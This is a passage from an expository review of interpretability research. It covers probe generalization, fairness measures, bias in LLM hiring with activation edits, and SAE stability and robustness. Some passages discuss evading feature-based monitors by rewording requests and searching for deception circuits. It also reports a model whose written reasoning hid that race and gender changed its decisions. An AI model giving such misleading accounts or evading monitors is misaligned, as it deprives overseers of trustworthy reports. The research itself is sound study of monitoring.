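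Azizian and colleagues call the dissimilar directions nearly orthogonal, which is too strong for any pair whose similarity is close to 0.5, far above that of two random directions. The correlation also accounts for only about 35% of the variation in transfer, so the angle between the probes is at best part of the explanation. Another of their experiments provides better evidence. They took the probes from six datasets and used labels from the seventh to find the combination that worked best on it. That combination still did worse than a probe trained directly on the seventh dataset, so the seventh probe's direction contained something that the other six lacked.

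Other features of a dataset can make a probe look better than it is. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines RAGTruth, a set of answers that models wrote from supplied documents and people checked for unsupported claims. The three tasks are answering questions, summarizing, and turning structured data into text. LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers on the data task, compared with 52% and 46% on the others. A rule that flags every answer on the data task and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.71 without using the content of any answer. The data task's prompts also have a distinctive format (JSON), which a linear probe could recognize perfectly from the activations.

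The table compares this rule with five detectors that use LLaMA-2 7B's internals. The last column shows the results after Dubanowska and colleagues applied the same detectors to SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, without retraining them.

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every answer on the data task | 0.71 | not applicable |
| Linear probe (logistic regression) | 0.80 | 0.51 |
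| Random forest on activations | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Classifier on sparse autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| SAPLMA (small neural network on activations) | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP (attention and feed-forward signals) | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Every detector performed close to chance on the new dataset. Sparse autoencoder features, which researchers hope correspond to meaningful concepts, transferred no better than raw activations. Within RAGTruth, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.80 on the combined data to between 0.64 and 0.69 on individual tasks, which means that much of its apparent performance came from identifying the task.

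More recent work suggests that the task cue does not fully explain the probes' results. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also uses RAGTruth but applies the probe to a separate model that reads the answer, much as Obeso and colleagues did with long answers. Its AUROC is 0.894 on the combined data and 0.859 when averaged over the tasks, a much smaller drop. The researchers have not tested whether a probe trained on one reading model works on another, and they expect it would not. Aiersilan's *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 across four benchmarks. These scores come from held-out parts of the benchmarks used for training, where the earlier probes also did well. The score of 1.000 is a reason to check for a shortcut like the JSON prompts.

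Almost all of these results concern discrimination, meaning how well a probe separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A probe that transferred well by that measure could still give probabilities that are, say, 0.15 too high on a new dataset. Miao and Ungar's steering vectors did change stated confidence on other datasets, but this doesn't show how strongly to apply them there to make confidence accurate.

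The most practical finding may be that one probe can serve several tasks if its training data include all of them. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on all seven datasets, it did almost as well on each as a specialized probe. When they left a dataset out of training, the probe did substantially worse on it. The bank would therefore need labeled questions from the new country before relying on a probe there. It could also use those labels to choose a new temperature or conformal threshold, so the probe would be worth using only if it outperformed those methods.

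## Finding and reducing bias inside a model

A model can be well calibrated on average while its scores are too high for one group of people and too low for another. For example, a bank's model might give each of 200 loan applicants an 80% chance of repaying, and 160 might repay. But if 90 of the 100 applicants from one town repay and only 70 of the 100 from another, the score is 10 points too low for the first town and 10 points too high for the second. Equal calibration across groups is one of several measures of fairness that researchers use. A model usually cannot satisfy all of them at once, so anyone who claims to have removed bias needs to say which measure they used.

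### Why fairness measures conflict

Much of the debate about these measures concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Critics replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains how both claims could be true. She defines four measures for a tool that rates people high-risk when their score passes a threshold.

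| Measure | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Calibration | the share of people with each score who reoffend |
| Predictive parity | the share of high-risk people who reoffend |
| Error rate balance | the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate |
| Statistical parity | the share of people whom the tool rates as high-risk |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool nevertheless rates as high-risk. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it rates as low-risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of high-risk people who do reoffend, and the base rate p is the share of the whole group who do. These four numbers constrain one another:

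$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

A tool that predicts reoffending can have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 100 people but a different FPR in each. If 50 people in the first group reoffend, the tool correctly flags 40 of them and wrongly flags 10 of the other 50, for an FPR of 0.20. If 20 people in the second group reoffend, it correctly flags 16 of them and wrongly flags 4 of the other 80, for an FPR of 0.05. A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, but people in the first group who would not reoffend are four times as likely to receive one. A developer could lower the first group's FPR to 0.05 without changing its PPV, but its FNR would have to rise to 0.8, so the tool would miss 40 of the 50 reoffenders.

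In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the tool's positive predictive value and false negative rate had been the same for both groups, these base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The tool's false negative rate was also lower for Black defendants, which widened the difference. The base rates may reflect bias, because researchers usually measure reoffending by new arrests, and police may arrest members of one group more readily.

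Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores without a threshold. They require calibration within each group. They also require reoffenders to have the same average score, m₁, in both groups, and people who do not reoffend to have the same average score, m₀. In a calibrated group, the average score of all members equals the base rate, so pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀ = p. Rearranging gives

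$$m_0 = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1 - m_1)$$

If both groups have the same m₀ and m₁, they must also have the same p, unless m₁ is 1 and m₀ is 0, which means every prediction is certain and correct. All three conditions can therefore hold only when the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Even a model that nearly satisfies all three must have nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. The proof applies to any method of computing the scores, so making a model more interpretable cannot remove the conflict.

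Many tests of bias in language models avoid the conflict by using paired inputs. Researchers give a model the same résumé twice, changing only a sign of race or gender, such as the name. Because the two groups of applicants have identical qualifications, their base rates are equal by design, and any consistent difference in the model's decisions comes from that change. But passing this test does not show that the model chooses good employees, or that it is equally accurate for real groups of applicants, whose qualifications may differ.

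### Tracing bias to parts of a network

Paired inputs can also help researchers locate bias inside a network. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) adapted a method that statisticians use to study treatments. A drug may improve a patient's health directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effect on health. Mediation analysis separates the effect of the aspirin, called the mediator, from the drug's direct effect. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a sentence and the next word GPT-2 predicts.

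After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. With y for this ratio and z for the activation of the neuron under study, the total effect (TE) and the natural indirect effect (NIE) are

$$\text{TE} = \frac{y(\text{man})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1, \qquad \text{NIE} = \frac{y(\text{nurse},\, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1$$

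The total effect here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To get the indirect effect, the researchers kept the sentence about the nurse but gave the neuron the activation it had in the sentence about the man. If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the neuron's indirect effect would be 1. To get the direct effect, they changed the word but held the neuron at its original value. Researchers later used the same kind of swap, called activation patching, to look for stored facts.

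A few components accounted for most of the indirect effect. In GPT-2 Small, swapping 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as swapping all of them, and the first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. Among neurons, the largest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. On sentences about professions, the average total effect was 112 in the trained model and 0.12 in one with random weights, so the bias came from training.

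However, the total effect mixes stereotypes with ordinary grammar. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for the first sentence, but it should still give "he" a higher probability after "the man". If its second ratio were 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1 instead of zero. A component with a large indirect effect may carry information that the model needs to choose the right pronoun, so removing it could cause pronoun errors. Naseem cites this research to support the claim that interpretability enables targeted reductions in bias without extensive retraining. But Vig and colleagues set out to locate bias, and reducing it would still require changing the components and checking whether the model's decisions become fairer.

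### Prompts against bias in realistic hiring tests

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested finding and reducing bias inside models that make hiring decisions. They asked models whether to interview candidates whose descriptions differed only in signs of race or gender. One set of tests used 111 real résumés from IT workers. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about equal opportunity.

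In simple tests, these instructions worked, as earlier studies had found. Four open models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points in interview rates. The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and text about its culture from its careers page, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps grew to as much as 12 points. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11, and the text about Meta produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gaps consistently favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Gaps of similar size remained after the researchers deleted the language about diversity that came from Meta's careers page, so that language probably doesn't explain them.

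When the prompt included the Meta text, asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also demanded high selectivity. The simple tests may have shown smaller gaps partly because their decisions were less close. The four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in the simple setting, which left little room for a gap, and 40% to 83% in the realistic one. An employer who tests a screening tool only on candidates it would nearly always accept could easily miss its bias.

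### Removing a demographic direction

Karvonen and Marks then edited the open models' activations while the models ran. For each layer, they averaged the activations on texts about one group, r₊, and on texts about the other, r₋. They took the difference between the averages, divided each entry by its standard deviation so that highly variable entries would not dominate, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave one direction, u, for race and another for gender. They also computed the midpoint b between the two groups along each direction:

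$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u\bigr), \qquad v' = v - \sum_{d} (v \cdot u_d - b_d)\,u_d$$

Here v is an activation vector, v′ is the edited version, and the sum covers race and gender. As an example with one direction, let the group averages be (3, 1) and (1, 1), and ignore the division by standard deviations. The direction is (1, 0) and the midpoint is 2. Activations of (2.8, 5) and (1.3, 5) both become (2, 5), so later layers receive the same vector in either case. The edit leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The researchers applied it at every token and in every layer.

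A simpler edit sets the value along the direction to zero. In this example it would give (0, 5), which is further from what the model normally computes than the midpoint edit's result. Setting the value to zero left some models, such as Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers. With the midpoint edit, the gaps in interview rates were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

The edit also worked in settings unlike the ones the directions came from. Karvonen and Marks computed the directions from a synthetic dataset of short decision scenarios and tested them on real résumés. They also replaced the names with membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly white university, such as Georgetown or Emory. The models favored candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this gap too. The result suggests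 that a name and a college affect the decision partly through the same internal representation. An earlier, less successful attempt that they cite removed race-related information from two smaller models and cut bias by about half, but it generalized poorly to prompts with a different format.

The table gives the edit's effect on the MMLU knowledge test and on the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting.

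| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The models lost little knowledge after the edit, except for Gemma-3 12B, which lost 3.7 points. Its acceptance rate also rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but this explanation doesn't fit Gemma-3 12B well. If the acceptance rates of two equally large groups differ by 12 points and both end up somewhere between the original rates, the overall rate can change by at most 6 points. The edit seems to have made this model more likely to accept candidates regardless of group, which would matter to an employer with few interview slots.

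An employer could also remove the effect of names without looking inside the model, by submitting every résumé under the same set of names and averaging the answers. This would work with commercial models, whose activations customers cannot edit. It would not help with colleges, hobbies or writing style, because nobody can list every clue to a person's race or gender. The internal edit is most useful for these less obvious clues. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white candidates and only men and women, so their results don't establish that a single direction would be enough for age, disability or combinations of attributes.

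They also did not try to erase the models' general knowledge about race and gender, some of which is useful. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) studies whether researchers can remove bias while keeping this knowledge. One of its measures compares a model's guesses about who works in each profession with an equal split between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, gender bias ranged from 0.115 in a test of a small Gemma 2 model to 0.769 in a test of Llama 3.3 70B. A model that correctly guesses that most nurses are women scores as more biased than one that always guesses half, so a lower score could reflect less knowledge about the world rather than fairer decisions.

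### Audits of newer models

Studies from 2026 confirm that instructions alone are unreliable, but they also find that the direction and size of the bias vary. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models with Japanese prompts and Japanese-format résumés. All five favored women, even when the prompt told them to disregard the candidate's name and gender. The study replicates the failure of prompting in another language, but it did not test the internal edit.

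*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models, using more than 24,000 paired job postings for each. Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap went from 2.12 points in favor of white candidates in 2023 to 0.61 points in favor of Black candidates in 2024, and the audit found no gap in 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards favored women or neither gender. Because the direction of bias can change between models, an edit that moves activations to a midpoint seems preferable to one that always favors the same group, which could increase the bias once it has reversed. Finding no gap in one audit is also weak evidence that there is none in other settings, because Karvonen and Marks found that a careers page or a stricter threshold could make a gap reappear.

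The order in which a model reads the candidates can matter more than race or gender. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) had models choose between candidates and then reversed the order. Negative scores favor the marginalized group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −0.91 when the marginalized candidate came first and +0.68 when the other candidate did. The average of the two scores, about −0.11, measures the preference for a group, and half the difference between them, about 0.80, measures the preference for whoever came first. In hiring, all six models favored marginalized candidates, by 0.11 to 0.58, and first-listed candidates, by 0.42 to 0.80. Removing the directions for race and gender would presumably leave the preference for first-listed candidates in place. Karvonen and Marks could not have detected this preference, because their models judged one candidate at a time.

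### Whether internal bias predicts biased decisions

Employers and auditors would benefit if measuring a model's internals could warn them of bias before it affected anyone. The best-known evidence against this possibility comes from Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared two kinds of fairness measure across 19 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. Intrinsic measures examine the language model itself, for example by checking whether its vectors for a group's name lie closer to pleasant or unpleasant words. Extrinsic measures examine results in use, such as how often a toxicity detector built on the model wrongly flags harmless text that mentions the group.

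Models with large differences between groups on intrinsic measures did not consistently have large differences on measures of bias in use. For toxicity and sentiment, the 24 correlations between the two kinds of measure ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 13 were negative. For stereotypes, no correlation was significantly positive. Cao and colleagues warn that a developer who relied on intrinsic measures could miss bias that appears in use.

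Some of the disagreement arose because one intrinsic measure used pleasant and unpleasant words, while several of the extrinsic ones concerned toxicity. When the researchers recalculated the intrinsic measure with toxic words, eight of its nine correlations with toxicity measures rose and the other stayed the same. The correlation with gender bias in the toxicity of generated text went from 0.21 to 0.91. Most of the other correlations remained statistically insignificant, but only 12 of the models were suitable for the tests of generated text. With 12 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Extrinsic measures can also be unstable. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1 increased the share of GPT-2's sentences that a classifier rated as negative from 4.6% to 15.6%.

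Gupta and colleagues cite these results to argue that audits of outputs miss bias inside models. The results give as much reason to doubt the intrinsic measures, since a low correlation between two measures doesn't show which one is wrong. None of the intrinsic measures identified or changed a mechanism, and two of them used the model's probabilities for words or sentences, which are themselves outputs. The results therefore don't contradict those of Karvonen and Marks, who changed an internal representation and then measured the model's decisions. The claim that interpretability helps with fairness is well supported when researchers intervene in this way, but much less so when they infer fairness from an internal measurement alone.

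More recent measurements have the same difficulty. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies a direction that represents a person's expertise. Steering along it changed hiring decisions in every model tested. The internal signals that influence hiring differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. The paper concludes that tests of behavior often underestimate the distinctions a model makes internally. Such a distinction could be a hidden bias that a more selective prompt would reveal, or it could be too small to affect decisions. Running the same models with realistic company descriptions would help show which.

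In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks looked for sparse autoencoder features that influenced the decision in simple tests and checked which ones concerned race or gender. Models in which such features were more common seemed more biased in later, realistic tests. But there were few models and many ways to run the analysis, so the researchers worried that the pattern might not be real. They also could not consistently predict which instructions against bias would fail.

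### Fairness and explanations

Another version of the claim is that a model that explains its decisions well will also be fairer, or easier to make fair. The main evidence against it comes from Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis's *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023), which appeared at the TrustNLP workshop in 2024. As Gupta and colleagues summarize it, methods that improved fairness did not reliably improve explanations, and vice versa. We would expect this if fairness and explanation quality are separate properties. A biased decision can have an accurate explanation, which would mention the bias, and a fair decision can have a poor one.

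Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that fairness, accuracy and explainability are in structural tension that better engineering alone will not resolve. They also argue that explanations can be unfair. Even if a system treats every group alike in its explanations, some groups may be less able to understand or act on them. Without assumptions about causes, records of a system's decisions and explanations cannot establish whether its explanations are fair.

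The hiring tests show that a model's written explanation can be misleading. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they altered only the signs of race or gender. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, it accepted a candidate with a Black woman's name and called her military IT skills transferable. It rejected the same résumé under a white man's name, partly because the experience was mostly in government and the military. A reader would have found the rejection reasonable on its own and could have seen the bias only by comparing both answers.

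## Whether interpretations are themselves reliable

Karvonen and Marks exposed misleading explanations by changing a candidate's name and comparing the model's answers. Researchers can test their own interpretations similarly, by changing something that should make no difference and checking whether the interpretation changes. The table lists four such tests and a comparison of how useful different methods are.

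| Property | What researchers vary | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | the random weights from which a tool's training starts | the features it finds |
| Robustness | the wording of the input | the active features |
| Freedom from confounding | a cue that merely accompanies the property of interest, such as the format of a task | the tool's output |
| Uniqueness | the researchers or their method of analysis | the explanation |
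| Usefulness | the method, e.g. a sparse autoencoder or a prompt | the task and the data |

### Different starting weights

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If SAEs find the features that a model really uses, changing the seed should not change which features they find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed.

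The order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to match features between the two SAEs. It found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active, and once on the decoder weights, which are the directions that features add to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%.

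Training more SAEs reduced the problem slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs that penalize total activation were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep only the K strongest features for each input. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared, but they used smaller SAEs of the more stable kind.

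Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicted where the feature was active. The closest available partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, and features that appeared in more SAEs generally had better descriptions. Even so, the example shows that an auditor who fails to find a feature in one SAE cannot conclude that the model lacks it.

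### What changes from seed to seed

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked how much the unstable features matter. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each feature in one of them would reappear in another:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

Here X_i is the number of the other 95 SAEs that contain a feature whose cosine similarity to feature i is at least 0.7. The average probability was about 75%, well above the 42% for Pythia. The GPT-2 SAEs had half as many features, which tends to increase overlap, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder weights, so the difference doesn't show that GPT-2's features are inherently more stable.

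Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the SAEs or almost none. The researchers called a feature stable if its probability of reappearing was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. They removed features of each kind from the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions got worse. Because unstable features were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%), the researchers removed four times as many of them. Removing the unstable features still had a much smaller effect. Unstable features also tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

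This is reassuring for researchers who want to know what a model usually does, but less so for safety audits, because a feature active only on rare, dangerous requests could matter a great deal while hardly affecting average performance on ordinary text.

Features can also fail to match even when two SAEs have found the same part of the activation space. Suppose one SAE has features in the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has

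$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

No feature in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so none would count as shared. Yet both sets span the same three dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where the unstable features were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones and spanned much the same space from seed to seed. Researchers might therefore be justified in saying that a model stores information in a certain region, even when they should not rely heavily on the individual features one SAE finds there.

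The same team also built a more stable dictionary. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features most likely to reappear. After brief training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs first. Other researchers have tried to improve stability by tying features to examples in the data or by training SAEs on text that the model itself generated.

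### Reworded inputs

An SAE that is stable across seeds could still give different readings when someone rephrases a sentence. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this with sentences from Wikipedia. In each sentence they chose a word with several meanings and reworded the text before it. In the mildest change they replaced one word with a synonym, in the next they replaced all the content words before the chosen word, and in the strongest a language model rephrased the sentence.

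They compared the 20 strongest features at the chosen word before and after each change, using the Jaccard index. This is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. For example, two sets of 20 that share 10 features have an index of 10/30, or about 0.33. The tests covered SAEs and transcoders, similar networks that predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. The table gives the average index across layers.

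| Model | Tool | One synonym | All synonyms | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
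| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These numbers probably overstate the effect of ordinary rewording. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for several paraphrases and drew a box around them, spanning each entry's lowest to highest value. An algorithm then searched the box for the point that changed the active features most. If two paraphrases give activations of (1, 4) and (3, 2), the box also contains (1, 2) and (3, 4), which may not correspond to any sentence. Activations in these models have hundreds or thousands of entries, so the box contains a vast number of such combinations.

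The paper's main example, a request about how "someone" could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, has the same limitation. Four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" relate to biology, and all four disappear under the attack. The researchers attribute this to a trivial change, such as replacing "someone" with "somebody", but the features disappeared at a point the algorithm found inside the box. Someone trying to evade a monitor could supply only text, and might not find a sentence that produces those activations.

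A change in features is also not always an error, because a good interpretation should change when the model's computation does. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction in 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. The clearest evidence of a fault would be a change in the features while the model's output stayed the same. Li and colleagues had found that small adversarial changes can alter SAE interpretations. Ladner and Althoff cite this work, but their own comparison does not separate the cases where the output changed from those where it didn't.

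### What the formal bounds establish

Despite its title, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* does not prove that interpretation must fail. It defines what it would mean for a tool to match a model and shows how to put limits on the mismatch. Let 𝓗_k be the box of activations at layer k. An SAE is δ-equivalent to the model on that box if

$$\lVert h - \text{SAE}_k(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}_k$$

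The norm is the largest error in any single entry. If an activation is (3, −1, 0.5) and the SAE reconstructs it as (2.6, −1.1, 0.7), the error is 0.4. The SAE is 0.4-equivalent only if no point in the box has a larger error. A transcoder's output is instead compared with that of the feed-forward layer it replaces.

Because the box contains infinitely many points, Ladner and Althoff estimate the smallest valid δ from both sides. For a lower bound, they use an attack to search for a point with a large error. For an upper bound, they use a verifier to calculate the range of values each feature can take over the whole box, and then the range of possible errors. For example, if a feature computes 2h − 1 and h lies between 1 and 3, its value lies between 1 and 5. Ladner and Althoff prove that the error never exceeds a verified δ, but this δ may be much larger than necessary because the verifier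 approximates the nonlinear steps.

In Wing's notation, D is the box, M is the model with its SAE, and P is the property that the error stays below δ. This is the type of guarantee she wanted for AI systems, but it covers only one layer at a time. To extend it to a whole model, all possible outputs of each block of layers would have to fit inside the next block's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes were about five times too small.

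Both bounds rose in GPT-2's later layers, so a conservative verifier cannot fully explain the larger errors there. However, retraining the layer-6 SAE with a penalty on the range of possible errors cut its upper bound by about 90% and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14. Much of the mismatch therefore came from how people usually train SAEs, not from a fundamental limit.

The retraining made the SAE less accurate close to the original text. In a separate test, the median upper bound rose from 11 to 30 for boxes that extended 0.01 in each direction, but fell from 320 to 95 for boxes that extended 0.1. The boxes around real paraphrases were larger, typically extending about 0.7, so the retrained SAE would probably be the better choice for someone worried about rewording.

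Ladner and Althoff could also prove that a feature would remain among the 20 strongest if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible value anywhere in the box. Usually only two or three features met this condition, even after retraining. The other 17 or 18 might stay among the 20 strongest in practice, but there is no guarantee.

Whether these limits matter depends on the use. If a company blocks requests based on which features are active, the worst case matters because attackers can try many wordings. A researcher studying how a model usually handles a topic would learn more from the average overlap across real sentences.

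A small δ also would not show that an interpretation is correct. An SAE with enough features could copy its input exactly, which would make δ zero without explaining anything. Two SAEs with different features could also both have a small δ. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that a tool can match the model closely and still have no feature for something unsafe.

### Confounded labels and rival explanations

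Probes can succeed for the wrong reason, as when probes for types of reasoning turned out to detect the format of the task. The readable labels given to SAE features have a similar weakness. Heap and colleagues (cited by both Gerasimov and colleagues and Ladner and Althoff) trained SAEs on untrained transformers with random weights. Automatic labeling still produced plausible descriptions, with scores similar to those for trained models. This is probably because even a random network passes on information about which words are in its input. A feature that responds to percent signs could therefore have a good description even if the model has learned nothing about percentages. Running the same analysis on an untrained model can help check claims about what a model learned in training.

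Even without such shortcuts, several explanations can fit the same evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a series of studies of small networks that learned group operations. A group operation is a rule for combining elements, such as turning two rearrangements of a list into a single one. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained the networks' method using representation theory, which describes the elements of a group as matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, equal-sized blocks that together make up a group. In 2025, another team showed that both explanations were incomplete and proposed a broader one that included them. Language models are larger and their tasks are less exactly defined, so researchers should expect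 even more rival explanations for them.

The review also describes the uniqueness problem for SAEs mathematically. Suppose that a model really does produce its activations from a true dictionary D* and a sparse set of coefficients z*, with some noise ε:

$$h = D^* z^* + \varepsilon$$

The features are identifiable if training recovers D* and z*, apart from their order and scale. In classical theory, this is possible when the feature directions are close enough to perpendicular, but language models probably store many overlapping directions. For example, the activation (2, 2) could come from two perpendicular features or one diagonal feature, and the activation alone is not enough to determine which the model used.

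Stability across seeds doesn't show that an SAE has found the directions the model uses, because an SAE that penalizes total activation will favor the diagonal whatever its seed, even if the model used the pair. One proposed solution is to fine-tune the language model along with the SAE and force the directions to be perpendicular. This makes the features identifiable but also changes the model, so it could help a developer who plans to release the changed model but not an auditor examining an existing one.

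### Causal checks

Much of the uncertainty remains because researchers have only observed activations, so the usual reply is to intervene. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring whether a set of components S is necessary, sufficient and specific to a behavior. Let M be the model's score on that behavior, and let the effect of S on a task be the drop in the score when researchers replace the activations of S with neutral reference values. Then

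$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{S replaced})}{M(\text{original})}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{all but S replaced})}{M(\text{original})}$$

$$\text{Specificity} = \frac{|\text{effect of S on the target behavior}|}{\sum |\text{effects of S on the target and control behaviors}|}$$

Suppose a model scores 0.80 on a task. Replacing the activations of ten attention heads lowers the score to 0.20, so their necessity is 0.75. Keeping only those ten and replacing everything else gives a score of 0.48, so their sufficiency is 0.60. If replacing the ten heads also lowers the score on two unrelated tasks by 0.30 each, their specificity is 0.60/1.20, or 0.50. A researcher who reported only necessity might call these heads the mechanism for the task, although replacing them lowers the scores on the other two tasks by the same amount in total. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing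 these scores with those for random sets of components of the same size.

These tests can underestimate the importance of components that back one another up, which may be why removing single features had so little effect in the CORAL experiments. According to the review, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and they typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behavior. The unexplained part may include the unusual cases that matter most for safety.

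Interpretations can also be unreliable when researchers trace a circuit through a replacement for the model, because the replacement may behave differently. For example, when researchers replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders, the resulting system's top prediction matched the original's on only about 50% of prompts. Researchers can make the match exact for a single prompt by keeping the original attention patterns and adding a correction at each layer, but the corrections remain unexplained.

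Failing to find a deceptive mechanism in the replacement is therefore weak evidence that the original model has none. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to report exactly what they searched, for example that they found no deception circuit among the top-scoring 10% of components.

The review combines these checks into a framework that covers causal validity, stability, how accurately a method measures each component's effect, how much of the behavior it explains, and whether people can understand and use the result. The framework is sensible, but the field still lacks shared benchmarks based on it, and different kinds of tools use measures that are hard to compare.

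### Comparisons with simpler methods

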